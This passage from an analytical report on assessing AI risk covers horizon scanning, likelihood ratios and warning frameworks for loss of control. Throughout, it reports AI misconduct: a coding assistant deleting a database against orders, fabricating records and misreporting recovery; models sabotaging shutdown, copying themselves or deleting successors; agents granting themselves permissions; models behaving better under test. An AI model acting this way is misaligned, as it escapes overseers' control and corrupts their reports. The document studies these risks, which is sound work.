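The OECD states in one place that the 1,000 daily events yield around 10 incidents or hazards, and in another that the Monitor detects an average of 30 a day. The two figures may come from different periods. Small changes in a filter's accuracy could also explain the gap, because they have large effects when genuine cases are rare. If 10 of the 1,000 events were genuine, a filter that caught 95% of them and let through 2% of the other 990 would produce about 29 entries, about 20 of them false. A second filter of the same quality would cut this to about nine genuine entries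 and fewer than one false one, if its mistakes were independent of the first filter's. Two models from the same company probably make many of the same mistakes on the same text, so the real gain would be smaller. Assessors should read the articles behind an entry before they rely on its label.

According to *Trouble on the horizon*, a review of methods for anticipating biological invasions, researchers often confuse horizon scanning with "environmental scanning", which gathers information about the near term. The Monitor covers recent events, so strictly speaking it does environmental scanning. A panel can still use it for issue-centred work, for example to learn that AI-enabled fraud has reached a country where nobody had reported it before.

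### Sentinel's weekly scan

Sentinel, a small nonprofit, looks further ahead, searching for early signs of global catastrophes of every kind, including those involving AI. Its open-source program *Eye of Sauron* collects material from Google News, the GDELT news database, a Chinese military news site, Wikipedia's current events page and other sources. It looks for events that could kill more than a million people, and for their precursors.

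Sentinel uses language models to filter the news, and software then groups related items. A person reviews what is left, and a team of forecasters discusses it and publishes a weekly brief with probabilities. Sentinel reports that it processes millions of news items a week. The forecasters judge what an event makes more likely, which the OECD's Monitor does not do.

The word "precursors" makes Sentinel's criterion difficult to apply. News stories rarely mention that an event could be the first step towards a million deaths, so the language model has to infer this, and it may fail to do so for the kind of event nobody has imagined. A person reviewing the model's selections can correct false alarms but not omissions, because they never see the items it discarded.

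Cost is another limit. In *Sentinel*, the group's leaders, rai and NunoSempere (2025), describe a plan to search about 100,000 Reddit forums at roughly 50 cents each. One pass would cost $50,000, a hundred times what Sentinel was then spending per month on access to models. They have found that they still get useful results when a cheap model reads everything first and a more expensive one reads only the promising items. Forums are attractive because people may describe a problem there before a journalist hears of it. Sentinel has searched Reddit for cases of "AI psychosis", in which people develop delusions during long conversations with a chatbot.

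In November 2025 Sentinel had five part-time forecasters. Its leaders wrote that with more money they could follow several escalating situations at once instead of having to "prioritize as ruthlessly". During a war, the brief could therefore leave out AI for a few weeks.

Sentinel reports a Brier score of 0.1777 for its forecasts. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Rai and NunoSempere admit that it is unclear what to compare their score with, because they do not select questions for difficulty. On questions about events that happen 5% of the time, someone who knew only that rate and always answered 5% would score under 0.05. Sentinel's score also covers only the questions the team thought to ask, so it does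 not account for catastrophes that the scan failed to notice.

### From signals to scenarios

Horizon scanning produces a list of developments, most of which will have no obvious place in the risk picture. *Using foresight to anticipate emerging critical risks*, an OECD working paper by Joshua Polchar, suggests next steps for governments. Polchar's method begins with a broad scan, including patents, crowd forecasts and generative AI, and continues with futures wheels, cross-impact analysis and "Risk-Worlds". It is meant to widen the range of possibilities that officials consider, not to predict one future.

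A futures wheel is a diagram with a development in the middle, its direct consequences in a ring around it, and their consequences in a second ring. For example, a panel might put cheap voice cloning in the middle. The first ring would include calls from scammers who pose as relatives and ask for money. In the second ring, people stop answering calls from unknown numbers, and hospitals can no longer reach patients by phone. Someone who thought only about fraud would miss this last consequence.

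In cross-impact analysis, the assessors ask how much one development would change the probability of another. This can expose inconsistent estimates. The invented panel from earlier puts the chance of a severe AI-enabled cyberattack within five years at 10%. Suppose it also sees a 30% chance that freely downloadable models will catch up with the best commercial ones, and believes that this would raise the chance of an attack to 20%. The overall 10% is then correct only if the chance of an attack without this development is 5.7%, because 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 5.7% = 10%. If the members think that the chance of an attack would still be 10% without the development, they should correct their overall figure to 13%, even though they have no new evidence.

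Risk-Worlds are scenarios of different futures that officials use to explore how the same risks would arise and interact in each. A panel could imagine a loss of control in a world where three companies run nearly all advanced AI, and again in one where anyone can run it at home. Switching the system off might be possible only in the first world. OODA Loop's *Strategic Foresight and Scenario Planning for Emerging Critical Risks* recommends using these worlds to test whether a government's strategies would work in each. The JRC (2024), the European Commission's research service, similarly built several "snapshots of the future" from weak signals and identified ten clusters of risks in them.

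These methods can also mislead, because people tend to judge an outcome more probable after imagining it in detail. A panel may therefore leave a vivid workshop more worried than it arrived. An invented story is not an observation, so its likelihood ratio under the odds rule is 1. A scenario is a good reason to add a pathway to the risk picture, name indicators for it or correct an inconsistency, but not to raise a probability.

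Scenarios also have little effect if nobody acts on them. The OECD's *Strengthening national systems for managing emerging critical risks* found that few of the countries it examined regularly rehearse their response to emerging risks. Israel runs regular exercises with several agencies. South Korea has held some too, but could connect them better to its foresight work.

### How well past scans have done

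Few people have checked whether horizon scans find the developments that later turn out to matter. *Reporting Horizon Scanning Studies* notes that the field has no standard guidance on reporting scans, which makes them hard to compare.

The best test of horizon scanning is *Ten Years On*, which revisited the 15 issues chosen for the first conservation scan in 2009. The scan's organisers reviewed each topic, counted how often scientists and journalists had mentioned it, and scored how much its importance had changed. Five issues had become prominent and had widespread effects, six had moderate effects, one had little effect, and three had not emerged. The hit rate is therefore 33% if only the major developments count, or 73% with the moderate ones. With only 15 issues, the long-run rate of major hits could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 58%. The assessment was also not independent,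 because the organisers were judging their own choices.

The scans were also early, which is more impressive. Their five major issues included microplastic pollution, and when researchers questioned 12 conservation organisations in 2010, most had not heard of it. Kemp and colleagues report that the annual scans identified microplastics, cultivated meat and gene editing of invasive species about six years before they attracted public attention. They also cite a review that found a long-running Delphi study of the health sector was accurate on 14 of 18 issues (78%).

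Scanners seem to be worse at predicting when an issue will matter than at choosing issues. In 2017 the bioengineering panel listed "platform technologies" for fighting pandemics, which developers can adapt quickly to a new disease, and expected them to become most relevant in more than ten years. Three years later, many of the candidate vaccines against COVID-19 used such platforms. The panel had chosen the right issue, but a health ministry that trusted its timing would have given it the lowest priority.

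A hit rate also depends on how generously reviewers match issues to later events. The 2016 conservation scan included artificial superintelligence, and Sutherland and colleagues now describe it as an issue that has developed rapidly. Their evidence is that conservationists use AI to identify species and analyse recordings, which is a long way from superintelligence. A strict reviewer would call this a different development and not count it as a hit.

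Successful warnings can look like failures. The same scan warned that fishing fleets might move into the central Arctic Ocean as the ice melted. In 2021 an international agreement came into force that bans unregulated fishing there for at least 16 years. Sutherland and colleagues write that nobody can determine whether listing an issue influenced what happened to it. A government that looked only at outcomes would count the Arctic warning as a false alarm, and could do the same with an AI warning that persuaded companies to fix a problem.

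These figures cover only the issues on a list, so scanners could get a perfect score by listing three certainties. Wintle and colleagues call for research into issues that became important although no scan had mentioned them. For an AI assessor, a record like this justifies watching a listed issue, but its being listed should change a probability very little. The record also took ten years to compile, which is too long for AI. A panel could check its own list after one year and again after two.

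### What scans miss

One way to estimate how many developments a scan misses is to compare it with another scan of the same field. Ng, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *PD156 Scanning The Right Horizons*, compared the medical technologies that Singapore's scanners had assessed with a Canadian agency's list of ten top trends. With two longer lists, the overlap can be used to estimate the total number of developments. Suppose one team finds 40 important AI developments in a quarter and another finds 30, with 12 on both lists. The first team found 12 of the second team's 30, or 40%. If it found 40% of all important developments, there were about 100, and the two teams together missed about 42. This assumes that the teams work independently. If they read the same newspapers, their lists will overlap more and the calculation will overestimate their coverage.

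Shared blind spots are common because some kinds of events rarely become public, most importantly those inside AI laboratories. The OECD accepts that its Monitor probably covers only a subset of all incidents and hazards, since it depends on news reports. The July attack by OpenAI's agents came to light because the victim, Hugging Face, was another company. If the agents had attacked only OpenAI's own systems, there might have been no public report.

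The absence of reported incidents at laboratories is therefore weak evidence of safety. If companies disclosed one in five serious internal incidents, the chance of seeing no disclosure in a three-month period would be 80% if one such incident had happened and 100% if none had. The likelihood ratio is 0.8, so the panel should lower its odds of an incident by only a fifth. Experts can do better than software here because, as *A 2026 horizon scan for biodiversity conservation in South Africa* points out, people can contribute knowledge that is not yet online and recognise new issues for which no search terms exist. A panel that includes laboratory staff may hear about problems early, although their contracts may prevent them from describing the details.

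Governments also keep bad news quiet. Wintle and colleagues give the example of a suspected oyster disease, which authorities might be slow to disclose because it could hurt trade. An agency whose AI system has wrongly stopped people's benefits has a similar reason to delay disclosure.

Language and geography limit both kinds of scan. About 700 people contributed to the 2026 conservation scan, but the organisers report only that more than 10% came from outside Europe, North America, Australia, New Zealand and Japan, although most of the world's people live outside those places. The 2020 bioengineering panel lost its members from Peru, Zambia and Malaysia between the first scoring and the workshop. Sentinel reads Chinese military news, which is useful for tracking wars but will rarely mention an AI system that gave patients in a provincial hospital the wrong dose. If only a local paper reports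 such a case, the scanners may never see it. Machine translation has made this easier to fix, and a panel can also assign a member to follow the press in each major language.

Keyword searches can miss new developments because the searcher needs some idea of what to look for. Before "AI psychosis" had a name, a worried parent might have written online that a son had stopped sleeping and believed he had a mission, perhaps without mentioning AI. Gaps in a panel's expertise cause a related problem. The conservation scanners wrote in The Applied Ecologist's Blog that they had struggled to find members with a good grasp of the wide range of new technologies. An AI panel is more likely to have plenty of members who understand models and few who know how a hospital or a bank works.

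Slow changes are the hardest to find because no single event makes them news. Sutherland and colleagues report that the world's soils lost 1,614 billion tonnes of water between 2000 and 2002, more than the ice that Greenland lost between 2002 and 2006. Scientists did not detect the loss until new analyses appeared in 2025. In AI, similar changes could include doctors gradually losing skills that they hand over to software, or officials checking a system's recommendations less and less before approving them. No scan of the news will find these changes. Assessors have to choose a few measurements in advance, such as how often hospital staff overrule an AI system's advice, and repeat them every quarter.

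## Deciding which events count

After a few months of scanning, a panel may have collected hundreds of items, most of which should not change the risk picture. Assessors can sort them by asking five questions about each one:

1. Has anyone verified it?
2. Is it new, or a repeat of an event that the panel has already counted?
3. Does it meet a stated definition, such as the OECD's definition of an incident or a hazard?
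4. Which pathway does it bear on?
5. Would it be less expected if that pathway were unlikely?

It saves work to check an event's source before estimating how expected the event was, because the check may take minutes while the estimate can take a panel an afternoon. This order also guards against bias, because people who begin by asking what a story means for their risk estimate tend to check unwelcome stories more strictly than welcome ones.

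### Applying the five questions

To verify a reported event, an assessor finds out who observed it, whether anyone independent confirms it, and whether the source gains from the claim. The OECD does not check the news reports behind the entries in its AI monitor, so an entry does not verify an event. The OECD plans to add court rulings and regulators' decisions, which would be stronger evidence because a judge or official has usually heard objections to the facts.

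A report is stronger evidence once it has been verified. Suppose a certain kind of AI-enabled break-in has a 10% chance of happening this year if a severe cyberattack is coming and a 2% chance if not, so its likelihood ratio is 5. Suppose also that newspapers report such a break-in 90% of the time when it happens and wrongly report one 5% of the time when it doesn't. The chance of reading such a story is then 13.5% if a severe attack is coming (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.05) and 6.7% if not, so the likelihood ratio of the unconfirmed story is only about 2. Confirmation from the victim would bring it back close to 5.

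Journalists return to a big story with each new disclosure or hearing, so the same event often appears in the news several times. If a panel counted three rounds of coverage of one event with a likelihood ratio of 2 as three events, it would raise the invented 10% probability of a severe cyberattack to 47% instead of 18%. If a follow-up story contains a new fact, such as a second victim, the panel should count only that fact. Reports also repeat old findings. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), a study from the American think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, presents 11 groups of findings, all from 2025 or earlier. A panel that had followed the research would have little reason to change its estimate when the study came out in February.

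To apply the OECD's definitions of an incident and a hazard, an assessor first has to decide whether an AI system was involved. The OECD counts a machine-based system as AI if it "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". Software that applies a fixed formula to benefit claims would probably not qualify, even if it caused serious harm.

Many important developments, such as new laws, are neither incidents nor hazards. The panel should leave them out of its incident count but still weigh them as a different kind of evidence. It also needs its own rule for applying the word "plausibly" in the definition of a hazard, because almost any capable model could plausibly contribute to harm. One option is to accept a hazard only if the assessor can list the steps that remain between the event and the harm.

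Assigning an item to a pathway is hardest for loss of control, because experts have not agreed on what the term means. In *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) reviewed definitions in laws, expert statements and research. They warn that without a workable definition, people may raise false alarms over minor events and miss real warnings.

Whether an event counts as loss of control can depend on the definition. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe a 2025 case in which an AI coding assistant deleted a live database despite repeated instructions not to make any changes. It then created over 4,000 fake user records, which hid the deletion, and wrongly reported that nobody could restore the data. Read literally, a US Senate bill would count this as a loss-of-control scenario because it covers AI systems that behave contrary to instructions. The Singapore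 Consensus, an expert statement on research priorities, would not, because it requires that people have no clear path to regaining control.

Stix and colleagues distinguish three degrees of severity instead of asking only whether an event was a loss of control. A "deviation" causes some harm but is relatively easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction. The deleted database was a deviation. A panel can treat deviations as evidence about the pathway without recording each one as a loss of control.

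### Why drama is a poor guide

The question about expectation matters most because it determines the likelihood ratio, and therefore how far an event can change an estimate. Even a dramatic event can have a ratio close to 1, in which case it should barely change the estimate.

Suppose, for example, that a chatbot tells a journalist it wants to be free, and millions of people watch the video. Chatbots learn from human writing, including science fiction, so such a video might appear in a given year with a probability of 90% if a serious loss of control is likely and 80% if it isn't. The ratio is 1.1, which raises the invented 2% for loss of control to 2.2%. In the same week, a routine audit finds that an AI agent at a bank has been giving itself extra permissions for a month, and the finding gets no attention outside the bank. If the panel gives such a finding a probability of 15% when loss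 of control is likely and 5% when it isn't, the ratio is 3, which should raise the same 2% to 5.8%.

An attack that closes 40 hospitals is better evidence of how severe such attacks can be than one that closes a single clinic, so it may justify changing the severity estimate even if everyone expected an attack. Because dramatic events are hard to hide, a year without any is more reassuring than a year without reports of agents giving themselves permissions, which companies may not notice or disclose.

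### Four items from 2026

The table applies the first four questions to four very different items that a panel could have considered in 2026. The criminal case is invented and the other three are real.

| Item | Verified? | New? | OECD label | Pathway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An OpenAI model solves Zero Energy, the British AI Security Institute's simulated company network | Yes, the institute ran the test | Yes | Hazard at most | Cyberattack |
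| OpenAI finds that its models misbehave less when they detect a test | Partly, an outside group took part | Only if the panel missed it in 2025 | Hazard at most | Loss of control |
| A gang uses a chatbot to break into 12 dental clinics and demand ransoms (invented) | Partly, one security firm reports it | Yes | Incident | Cyberattack |
| The White House reportedly asks two companies to hold back new models from British testers | No, press reports only | Yes | Neither | Several |

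Models keep improving and eventually beat almost any hard test, so the record Zero Energy result matters only if it came sooner than the panel expected. If members predicted it when they last set the cyberattack figure, their estimate already includes it. If they expected the test to go unbeaten for two years, they have learned that models' skill is growing faster than they thought. Even then, they could disagree about whether a lack of skill is what holds attackers back.

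In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deception, reported that models showed less covert behaviour when their written reasoning showed awareness of being tested. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues included this finding in their February 2026 study. A pessimist would conclude that models may behave worse in real use than in tests. An optimist would reply that testers can look for this awareness in the written reasoning, and that OpenAI has developed training that reduces covert behaviour. The pessimist could answer that part of this reduction seems to come from the models noticing tests.

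This finding also weakens the evidence from passed safety tests. Suppose a safe model passes a certain test 95% of the time and a dangerous one 50% of the time. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of 0.53 for danger, which is fairly reassuring. If dangerous models instead pass 85% of the time because they often notice the test, the ratio is 0.89, and a pass provides very little reassurance. A panel that accepts OpenAI's finding should therefore give less weight to the clean test results it has already counted.

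Of the four items, only the extortion of the dental clinics has clearly caused harm, but it could be the least informative. Criminals try any tool that saves them time, so a panel would expect cases like this whether or not a severe attack was coming. The case could be more informative if the gang's members were teenagers with no hacking experience, because the chatbot may then have supplied an ability that used to be rare. The chat records would help show whether it did, but the company that runs the chatbot would have to share them.

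The reported White House request fails the first question, so a strict panel would wait. The British minister's assurance that testing continued doesn't settle whether anyone made the request. If someone did, the request would itself be a cause of risk, because outside testing helps prevent the release of dangerous models. One assessor might raise several estimates slightly, while another might leave them unchanged and record that there will be less evidence from Britain in future.

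A policy change can also be evidence of both lower and higher risk. When a government passes a strict AI law after a frightening private briefing, the law lowers the risk, but its sudden passage suggests that officials know something alarming. Assessors who consider only the law's effects will estimate a lower risk than those who also consider why it passed.

### Indicators fixed in advance

Hindsight makes most events look predictable, so it is hard to estimate afterward how expected an event was. A panel can avoid much of this problem by writing down indicators in advance. Each entry needs a sign that someone can check, a deadline, the place to look, and the probability of seeing the sign both if the pathway is likely and if it is not.

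The invented panel could set a deadline of the end of 2027 for criminals to start selling a tool that breaks into company networks without human help, the event in the earlier example. Its members give this a 40% chance if a severe attack is coming within five years and a 10% chance if not. If the tool goes on sale by the deadline, the likelihood ratio is 4 and the panel's estimate of a severe attack rises from 10% to 31%. If it doesn't, the ratio is 60% ÷ 90%, or 0.67, and the estimate falls to 6.9%.

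Once the numbers are written down, the panel has to lower its estimate when nothing happens, which is easy to forget. It also cannot decide afterwards that the tool was never important. Members who disagree can record their own probabilities, so everyone can later see whose were closer.

### The Indications and Warning framework

The IST study applies a similar idea to loss of control. It uses "indications and warning", a method that emerged in the United States after the Second World War for anticipating missile launches and military build-ups. In this method, an indicator is something to watch for, and an indication is a documented case of it, in a laboratory or in real use. For example, resistance to being shut down is an indicator, and the matching indication is an experiment by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 trials.

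Tkeshelashvili and colleagues propose seven indicators, drawing on four closed meetings of experts, follow-up interviews and two crisis simulations:

- **Scheming:** secretly pursuing goals that the developers did not intend, while appearing to behave;
- **Manipulation:** finding and exploiting vulnerable users or weak oversight;
- **Deception:** systematically creating false beliefs in people;
- **Self-preservation:** avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement;
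- **Unauthorised resource acquisition:** obtaining access, permissions or outside help beyond what the system is allowed;
- **Goal misgeneralisation:** competently pursuing a goal that worked in training but is wrong elsewhere;
- **Model and behaviour drift:** gradually becoming less truthful or less safe over time.

In a simple example of goal misgeneralisation, researchers trained an AI agent on video game levels where a coin was always at the far right. When they moved the coin to the middle, the agent ignored it and ran to the right-hand end. It had learned to go right rather than to collect coins, and the researchers could not have told the difference from the training levels.

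The indications then determine a warning level:

| Level | What assessors have observed |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No indications in research, testing or real use |
| 1, low | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2, medium | Several research findings that converge on the same indicator, or isolated incidents in real use |
| 3, high | Several incidents in real use with a consistent pattern; two or more indicators in the same system; cases becoming more frequent or sophisticated |
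| 4, severe | Widespread incidents; three or more indicators in a single case; evidence of strategic concealment; measurable harm |
| 5, emergency | Failed control mechanisms, ineffective corrections and harm at scale |

The study takes no formal position on the world's current level on this scale, because that question is outside its scope. It also warns that loss of control may come about in ways nobody has foreseen, and that by Level 4 the systems in question may already be in use at scale.

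### Testing the warning levels

The study's own evidence does not clearly settle the level. The coding assistant that deleted a database was an isolated incident in real use, which is Level 2. But Tkeshelashvili and colleagues connect the case with deception, self-preservation and scheming. Two indicators in one system are enough for Level 3, and three in a single case are a condition for Level 4. The assistant also met two other Level 4 conditions by concealing the deletion and doing measurable harm. Only "widespread" incidents are missing, and because semicolons separate the conditions, it is unclear whether one is enough or all must hold.

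Laboratory findings cause a similar problem. Besides the shutdown experiment, the study describes tests in which several models occasionally copied themselves to another server or deleted their successors when they appeared to face replacement. The shutdown and replacement findings fit Level 1, because researchers saw the behaviour only in controlled tests, and also Level 2, because several findings point to the same indicator, self-preservation.

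The indicators can also include ordinary faults. Under goal misgeneralisation, the study includes an analysis of over 7,700 files of AI-generated code, about 12% of which contained security flaws. If every flaw counts as an indication of loss of control, incidents are already widespread. But people also write insecure code, and the study gives no comparable figure for them, so nobody can judge whether the flaws would be less common if loss of control were unlikely.

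The levels also do not specify a time period, so it is unclear whether a year without incidents would return the world to Level 1 or whether one case in 2025 keeps it at Level 2 permanently. Assessors could therefore defend any level from 2 to 4 on the study's evidence alone, before considering the July break-in at Hugging Face.

Most of these gaps are easy to close. The definitions could specify whether criteria are joined by "and" or "or", give a number of incidents for each level, count only the past 12 months and relate the count to the amount of AI use. Before publishing a level, IST could ask two teams to classify the same ten cases separately. Their disagreements would show where the wording needs work.

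A level is not a probability, so to use it in the odds rule, a panel would have to estimate how likely that level would be if loss of control were unlikely. With hundreds of millions of people using AI, isolated incidents are almost certain whether or not loss of control is likely, so reaching Level 2 should hardly change the estimated risk.

### Conditional trees

The IST indicators came from expert discussion, and the framework doesn't measure which of the seven would reveal the most. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) developed a method for measuring this. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg et al., 2024) begins with the question of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100, where extinction means a world population below 5,000.

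Researchers interviewed 21 AI experts and three "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of forecasting short-term questions. In interviews of about an hour each, they asked for an event that would greatly change the person's estimate of extinction risk, then for a later event that would change it further. The result is a tree in which each branch has its own probability of extinction. The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions precise enough to have clear answers. Eight superforecasters judged all of them quickly and a shortlist more carefully, and 11 experts concerned about AI risk judged parts of the shortlist.

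The measure they used is the value of information, which is the amount of uncertainty that the answer to a question would remove on average. Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *CruxBench*, write it like this:

*value of information = H(p) − q × H(p₁) − (1 − q) × H(p₀)*

Here *p* is the current probability of the outcome, *q* is the chance that the indicator occurs, *p₁* is the new probability if it occurs, and *p₀* is the new probability if it doesn't. H measures uncertainty. It is 0 when the outcome is certain and 1 at a probability of 50%:

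*H(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂ (1 − x)*

Dividing the value of information by H(p) gives the share of the uncertainty that answering the question would remove. The hypothetical panel can use this share to compare its indicator about a criminal hacking tool with a more dramatic one, an AI-enabled attack that blacks out a capital city by the end of 2027. Its members give the blackout a 2% chance if a severe attack is coming within five years and a 0.1% chance if not.

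| | Hacking tool on sale | Blackout of a capital |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio if it occurs | 4 | 20 |
| Chance that it occurs | 13% | 0.3% |
| Estimate if it occurs | 31% | 69% |
| Estimate if it doesn't | 6.9% | 9.8% |
| Share of uncertainty removed | 8.2% | 0.9% |

The blackout would change the estimate far more than the hacking tool would, but it will almost certainly not happen, and the panel would learn almost nothing from its absence. So the hacking tool is about nine times more useful to monitor. The likelihood ratio is the right measure for an event that has already happened, while the value of information helps a panel choose what to monitor.

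McCaslin and colleagues found that, among questions due to be settled by 2030, theirs were on average nine times more informative than the most popular AI questions on public forecasting sites. A gap that large would arise by chance about one time in 40. For questions due later, the ratio was 11, but the evidence was too weak to rule out chance. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), a question series, lets anyone forecast the extinction question and its four most informative indicators.

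Among the 2030 questions, both the superforecasters and the experts gave the highest value to the one on whether AI systems will shut large numbers of people out of ordinary life, for example by freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for over a year or by keeping at least 5% of adults from voting. The superforecasters' average for this question depended heavily on one person, who gave the scenario a 0.5% chance but would have raised the probability of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. About half of this person's total extinction risk came from this scenario, so the question removed 25% of their uncertainty, compared with a superforecaster average of 3.6%. The study took 24 interviews and months of work, yet the superforecasters' highest-rated question for any date removed only 6.3%.

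The two groups' answers also show how the same fact can move people further apart. The experts put the probability of extinction at 17% on average and the superforecasters at 0.25%. If there were still no AI system by 2070 that was both broadly capable and safely aligned with human intentions, the experts' estimates would have risen by a factor of 1.5 on average, and the superforecasters' would have fallen by a fifth. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters took this outcome to mean that nobody had built such a capable system. A panel with both kinds of member should therefore collect each person's expectations before the event, rather than assume that the evidence will bring them together.

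All these figures describe how people say they would change their minds. Between July 2023 and the spring of 2024, before any of the 2030 questions had come due, two of the superforecasters roughly quadrupled their estimates of extinction risk, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. The change may have come from events in those months, or from thinking through the scenarios. FRI proposes to check whether people update as they predicted once the questions begin to resolve in 2030.

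Dai and colleagues measured actual changes of opinion, using prices on a prediction market. For each of 293 bets, they asked eight language models to write a question that would be answered within 30 days and whose answer should affect the bet's price. They then compared the average price in the 24 hours before and after each answer. Three leading models only narrowly beat a baseline that relied on random timing, and the others did no better than it. Traders may have anticipated some of the answers, which would make good questions look useless. Even so, a panel shouldn't expect a language model to draw up its list of indicators unaided.

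### Surprises and gaming

People often object that fixed lists miss surprises. FRI collected its indicators by October 2023, when few people had seen AI agents work for hours without supervision. The IST study describes unforeseen pathways as a central limitation. Assessors with a checklist may also stop looking at anything that isn't on it.

Lists can also be gamed. The first IST levels depend on whether a behaviour appears in research or in real use, so a developer that wanted to keep the warning level down could describe all its internal use of a model as research. It could also shut down a misbehaving agent early and never write a report, so that no indication exists. Models can also undermine an indicator, without anyone at the company intending it, if they behave better when they detect a test.

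A fixed list of indicators can miss unexpected events. The usual answer is open scanning, provided that each review also covers verified items that match no indicator. The panel can add the best of these to the next period's list and remove indicators that have become certain or irrelevant. Gaming is harder to prevent, but outside auditors can decide what counts as real use, and the panel can watch several signs of the same pathway, such as incident reports, insurance claims and customer complaints, because a company would find it difficult to influence all three.

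A panel should apply a stricter standard to unexpected events than to indicators it named in advance. If it looks through 500 items in a quarter, and each has a 1% chance of looking like a warning even when the danger is low, about five will look like warnings every quarter. A single indicator named in advance, with the same 1% chance, would give a false warning about once in 25 years. When an unlisted item seems alarming, the panel should ask how many other items could have seemed as alarming, and reduce the likelihood ratio accordingly. If it adds that kind of event to its list, it can use the full likelihood ratio the next time one occurs.

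## How far a single event should move the assessment

Suppose an AI agent at one laboratory escapes its test environment and breaks into another organisation's computers. The hypothetical panel has verified the story, found that it is new and assigned it to loss of control, which the members had given a 2% chance of happening within five years. They now have to decide how much to change that figure.

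The panel judges that a break-in like this had a probability of 0.6 if a serious loss of control is coming and 0.2 if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 0.6 ÷ 0.2 = 3, so the odds rise from 1/49 to 3/49, which raises the estimate from 2% to 5.8%. The panel should publish the old estimate beside the new one, because describing the same change as "almost tripled" or "still under 6%" would give readers very different impressions.

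One event can move the estimate only by a limited amount, because no probability can exceed 1. If such a break-in has a 0.2 chance even when no serious loss of control is coming, the ratio is at most 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5, and the new estimate is at most 9.3%. The panel can use this limit to test strong claims. Someone who thinks the break-in should raise the estimate from 2% to 50% is claiming a ratio of 49, and so has to believe that the break-in had at most about a 2% chance if no serious loss of control is coming.

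### Where the two probabilities come from

For common harms, assessors can use records to calculate how strongly a warning sign points to the harm. A fire service, for example, could divide the share of burned houses that had faulty wiring by the share of unburned houses that had it. Nobody can do this for a serious loss of control, because none has happened. The smaller incidents so far don't provide this ratio either, because nobody knows yet whether something much worse will follow them.

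The panel's two figures are therefore judgements. Members can base them on how often similar events have happened in other fields, such as ordinary software tests damaging live systems, or on a model of the safeguards that would have to fail. The best source is a forecast they wrote down before the event, as with the indicators.

Careful members can still differ a lot. In the table, three members agree on the 0.6 but disagree about how often such break-ins would happen if no serious loss of control were coming.

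| What the member believes | Probability if it is coming | Probability if it is not | Likelihood ratio | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratories are careless, so break-ins will happen anyway | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 3.0% |
| Break-ins happen now and then | 0.6 | 0.2 | 3 | 5.8% |
| Agents hardly ever do this unless something is badly wrong | 0.6 | 0.05 | 12 | 20% |

Nearly all of the disagreement comes from the smaller probability. If the member in the middle row raised the 0.6 to 0.9, the estimate would rise only from 5.8% to 8.4%. Panels would learn more by asking how many break-ins they should expect if everything turns out fine than by discussing, as they tend to, how a break-in could lead to disaster.

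A member who is unsure which row applies, and finds 0.4 and 0.05 equally plausible, should average the two probabilities before using the odds rule. The average is 0.225, the ratio is 0.6 ÷ 0.225 = 2.7, and the new estimate is 5.2%. Averaging the two results instead, 3.0% and 20%, gives 11%, which is too high. If break-ins were as rare as 0.05 implies, this one probably wouldn't have happened, so the fact that it did is evidence for 0.4.

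### A similar event at a second laboratory

Three months later, a second laboratory reports a similar break-in. If the panel multiplies by 3 again, the odds become 9 to 49 and the estimate reaches 15.5%. The second multiplication would be correct only if the second break-in were as informative after the first as it would have been on its own.

It probably isn't. The two laboratories are likely to train their models in similar ways, use the same tests and depend on some of the same commercial software. After the first break-in, other laboratories also search their records for similar cases, and journalists ask them what they found. The panel might therefore give the second break-in a probability of 0.9 if a serious loss of control is coming and 0.75 if it isn't, now that the first has happened. The ratio is 1.2, and the estimate rises from 5.8% to only 6.8%. The general rule is:

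*combined ratio = ratio of the first event × ratio of the second event, given that the first has happened*

The error grows with each report the panel overcounts. If five laboratories report break-ins and the panel counts each at the full likelihood ratio of 3, it will publish 83%, compared with 11% if it counts the first at 3 and the other four at 1.2.

A repeat can also be more informative than the original. Suppose the second laboratory had isolated its tests in response to the first break-in, and outside engineers had checked the work. The panel might give a break-in despite this isolation a probability of 0.3 if a serious loss of control is coming and 0.05 if it isn't. The ratio is 6, so a break-in would raise the estimate from 5.8% to 27%. If the isolation holds for the whole period, the ratio is 0.7 ÷ 0.95, or 0.74, and the estimate falls to 4.3%. The panel therefore needs to know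 what people changed between the two events.

### How close a near miss came

A likelihood ratio depends on how expected an event was, but after a near miss, people usually want to know how close it came to disaster. Nuclear engineers have a method for calculating this.

In 1978 a committee that had reviewed a major reactor safety study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) recommended that regulators learn more from real events at power plants. The accident at Three Mile Island followed a year later, and the NRC then set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) describes how the programme works:

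1. Plant operators send the NRC reports of unusual events, and contractors at Idaho National Laboratory review 100 to 200 of them a year.
2. The contractors discard about 85%, keeping those that meet a fixed criterion, such as a loss of outside power or the failure of an emergency cooling system.
3. An analyst checks the rest, often using simple worst-case assumptions to show that an event was minor.
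4. For the events that remain, the analyst adjusts a computer model of that particular plant to match what happened, and calculates the probability that the reactor core would have suffered damage.
5. A second analyst and a manager review the result, and the plant's operator has 30 days to comment on any event that counts as a precursor.

An event usually counts as a precursor if the probability of core damage is at least one in a million, and as a "significant" precursor if it is at least one in a thousand.

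The calculation treats anything that failed in the event as failed, and gives anything that worked its usual probability of failing, because it might not have worked on another day. This prevents an event from looking safe because of good luck.

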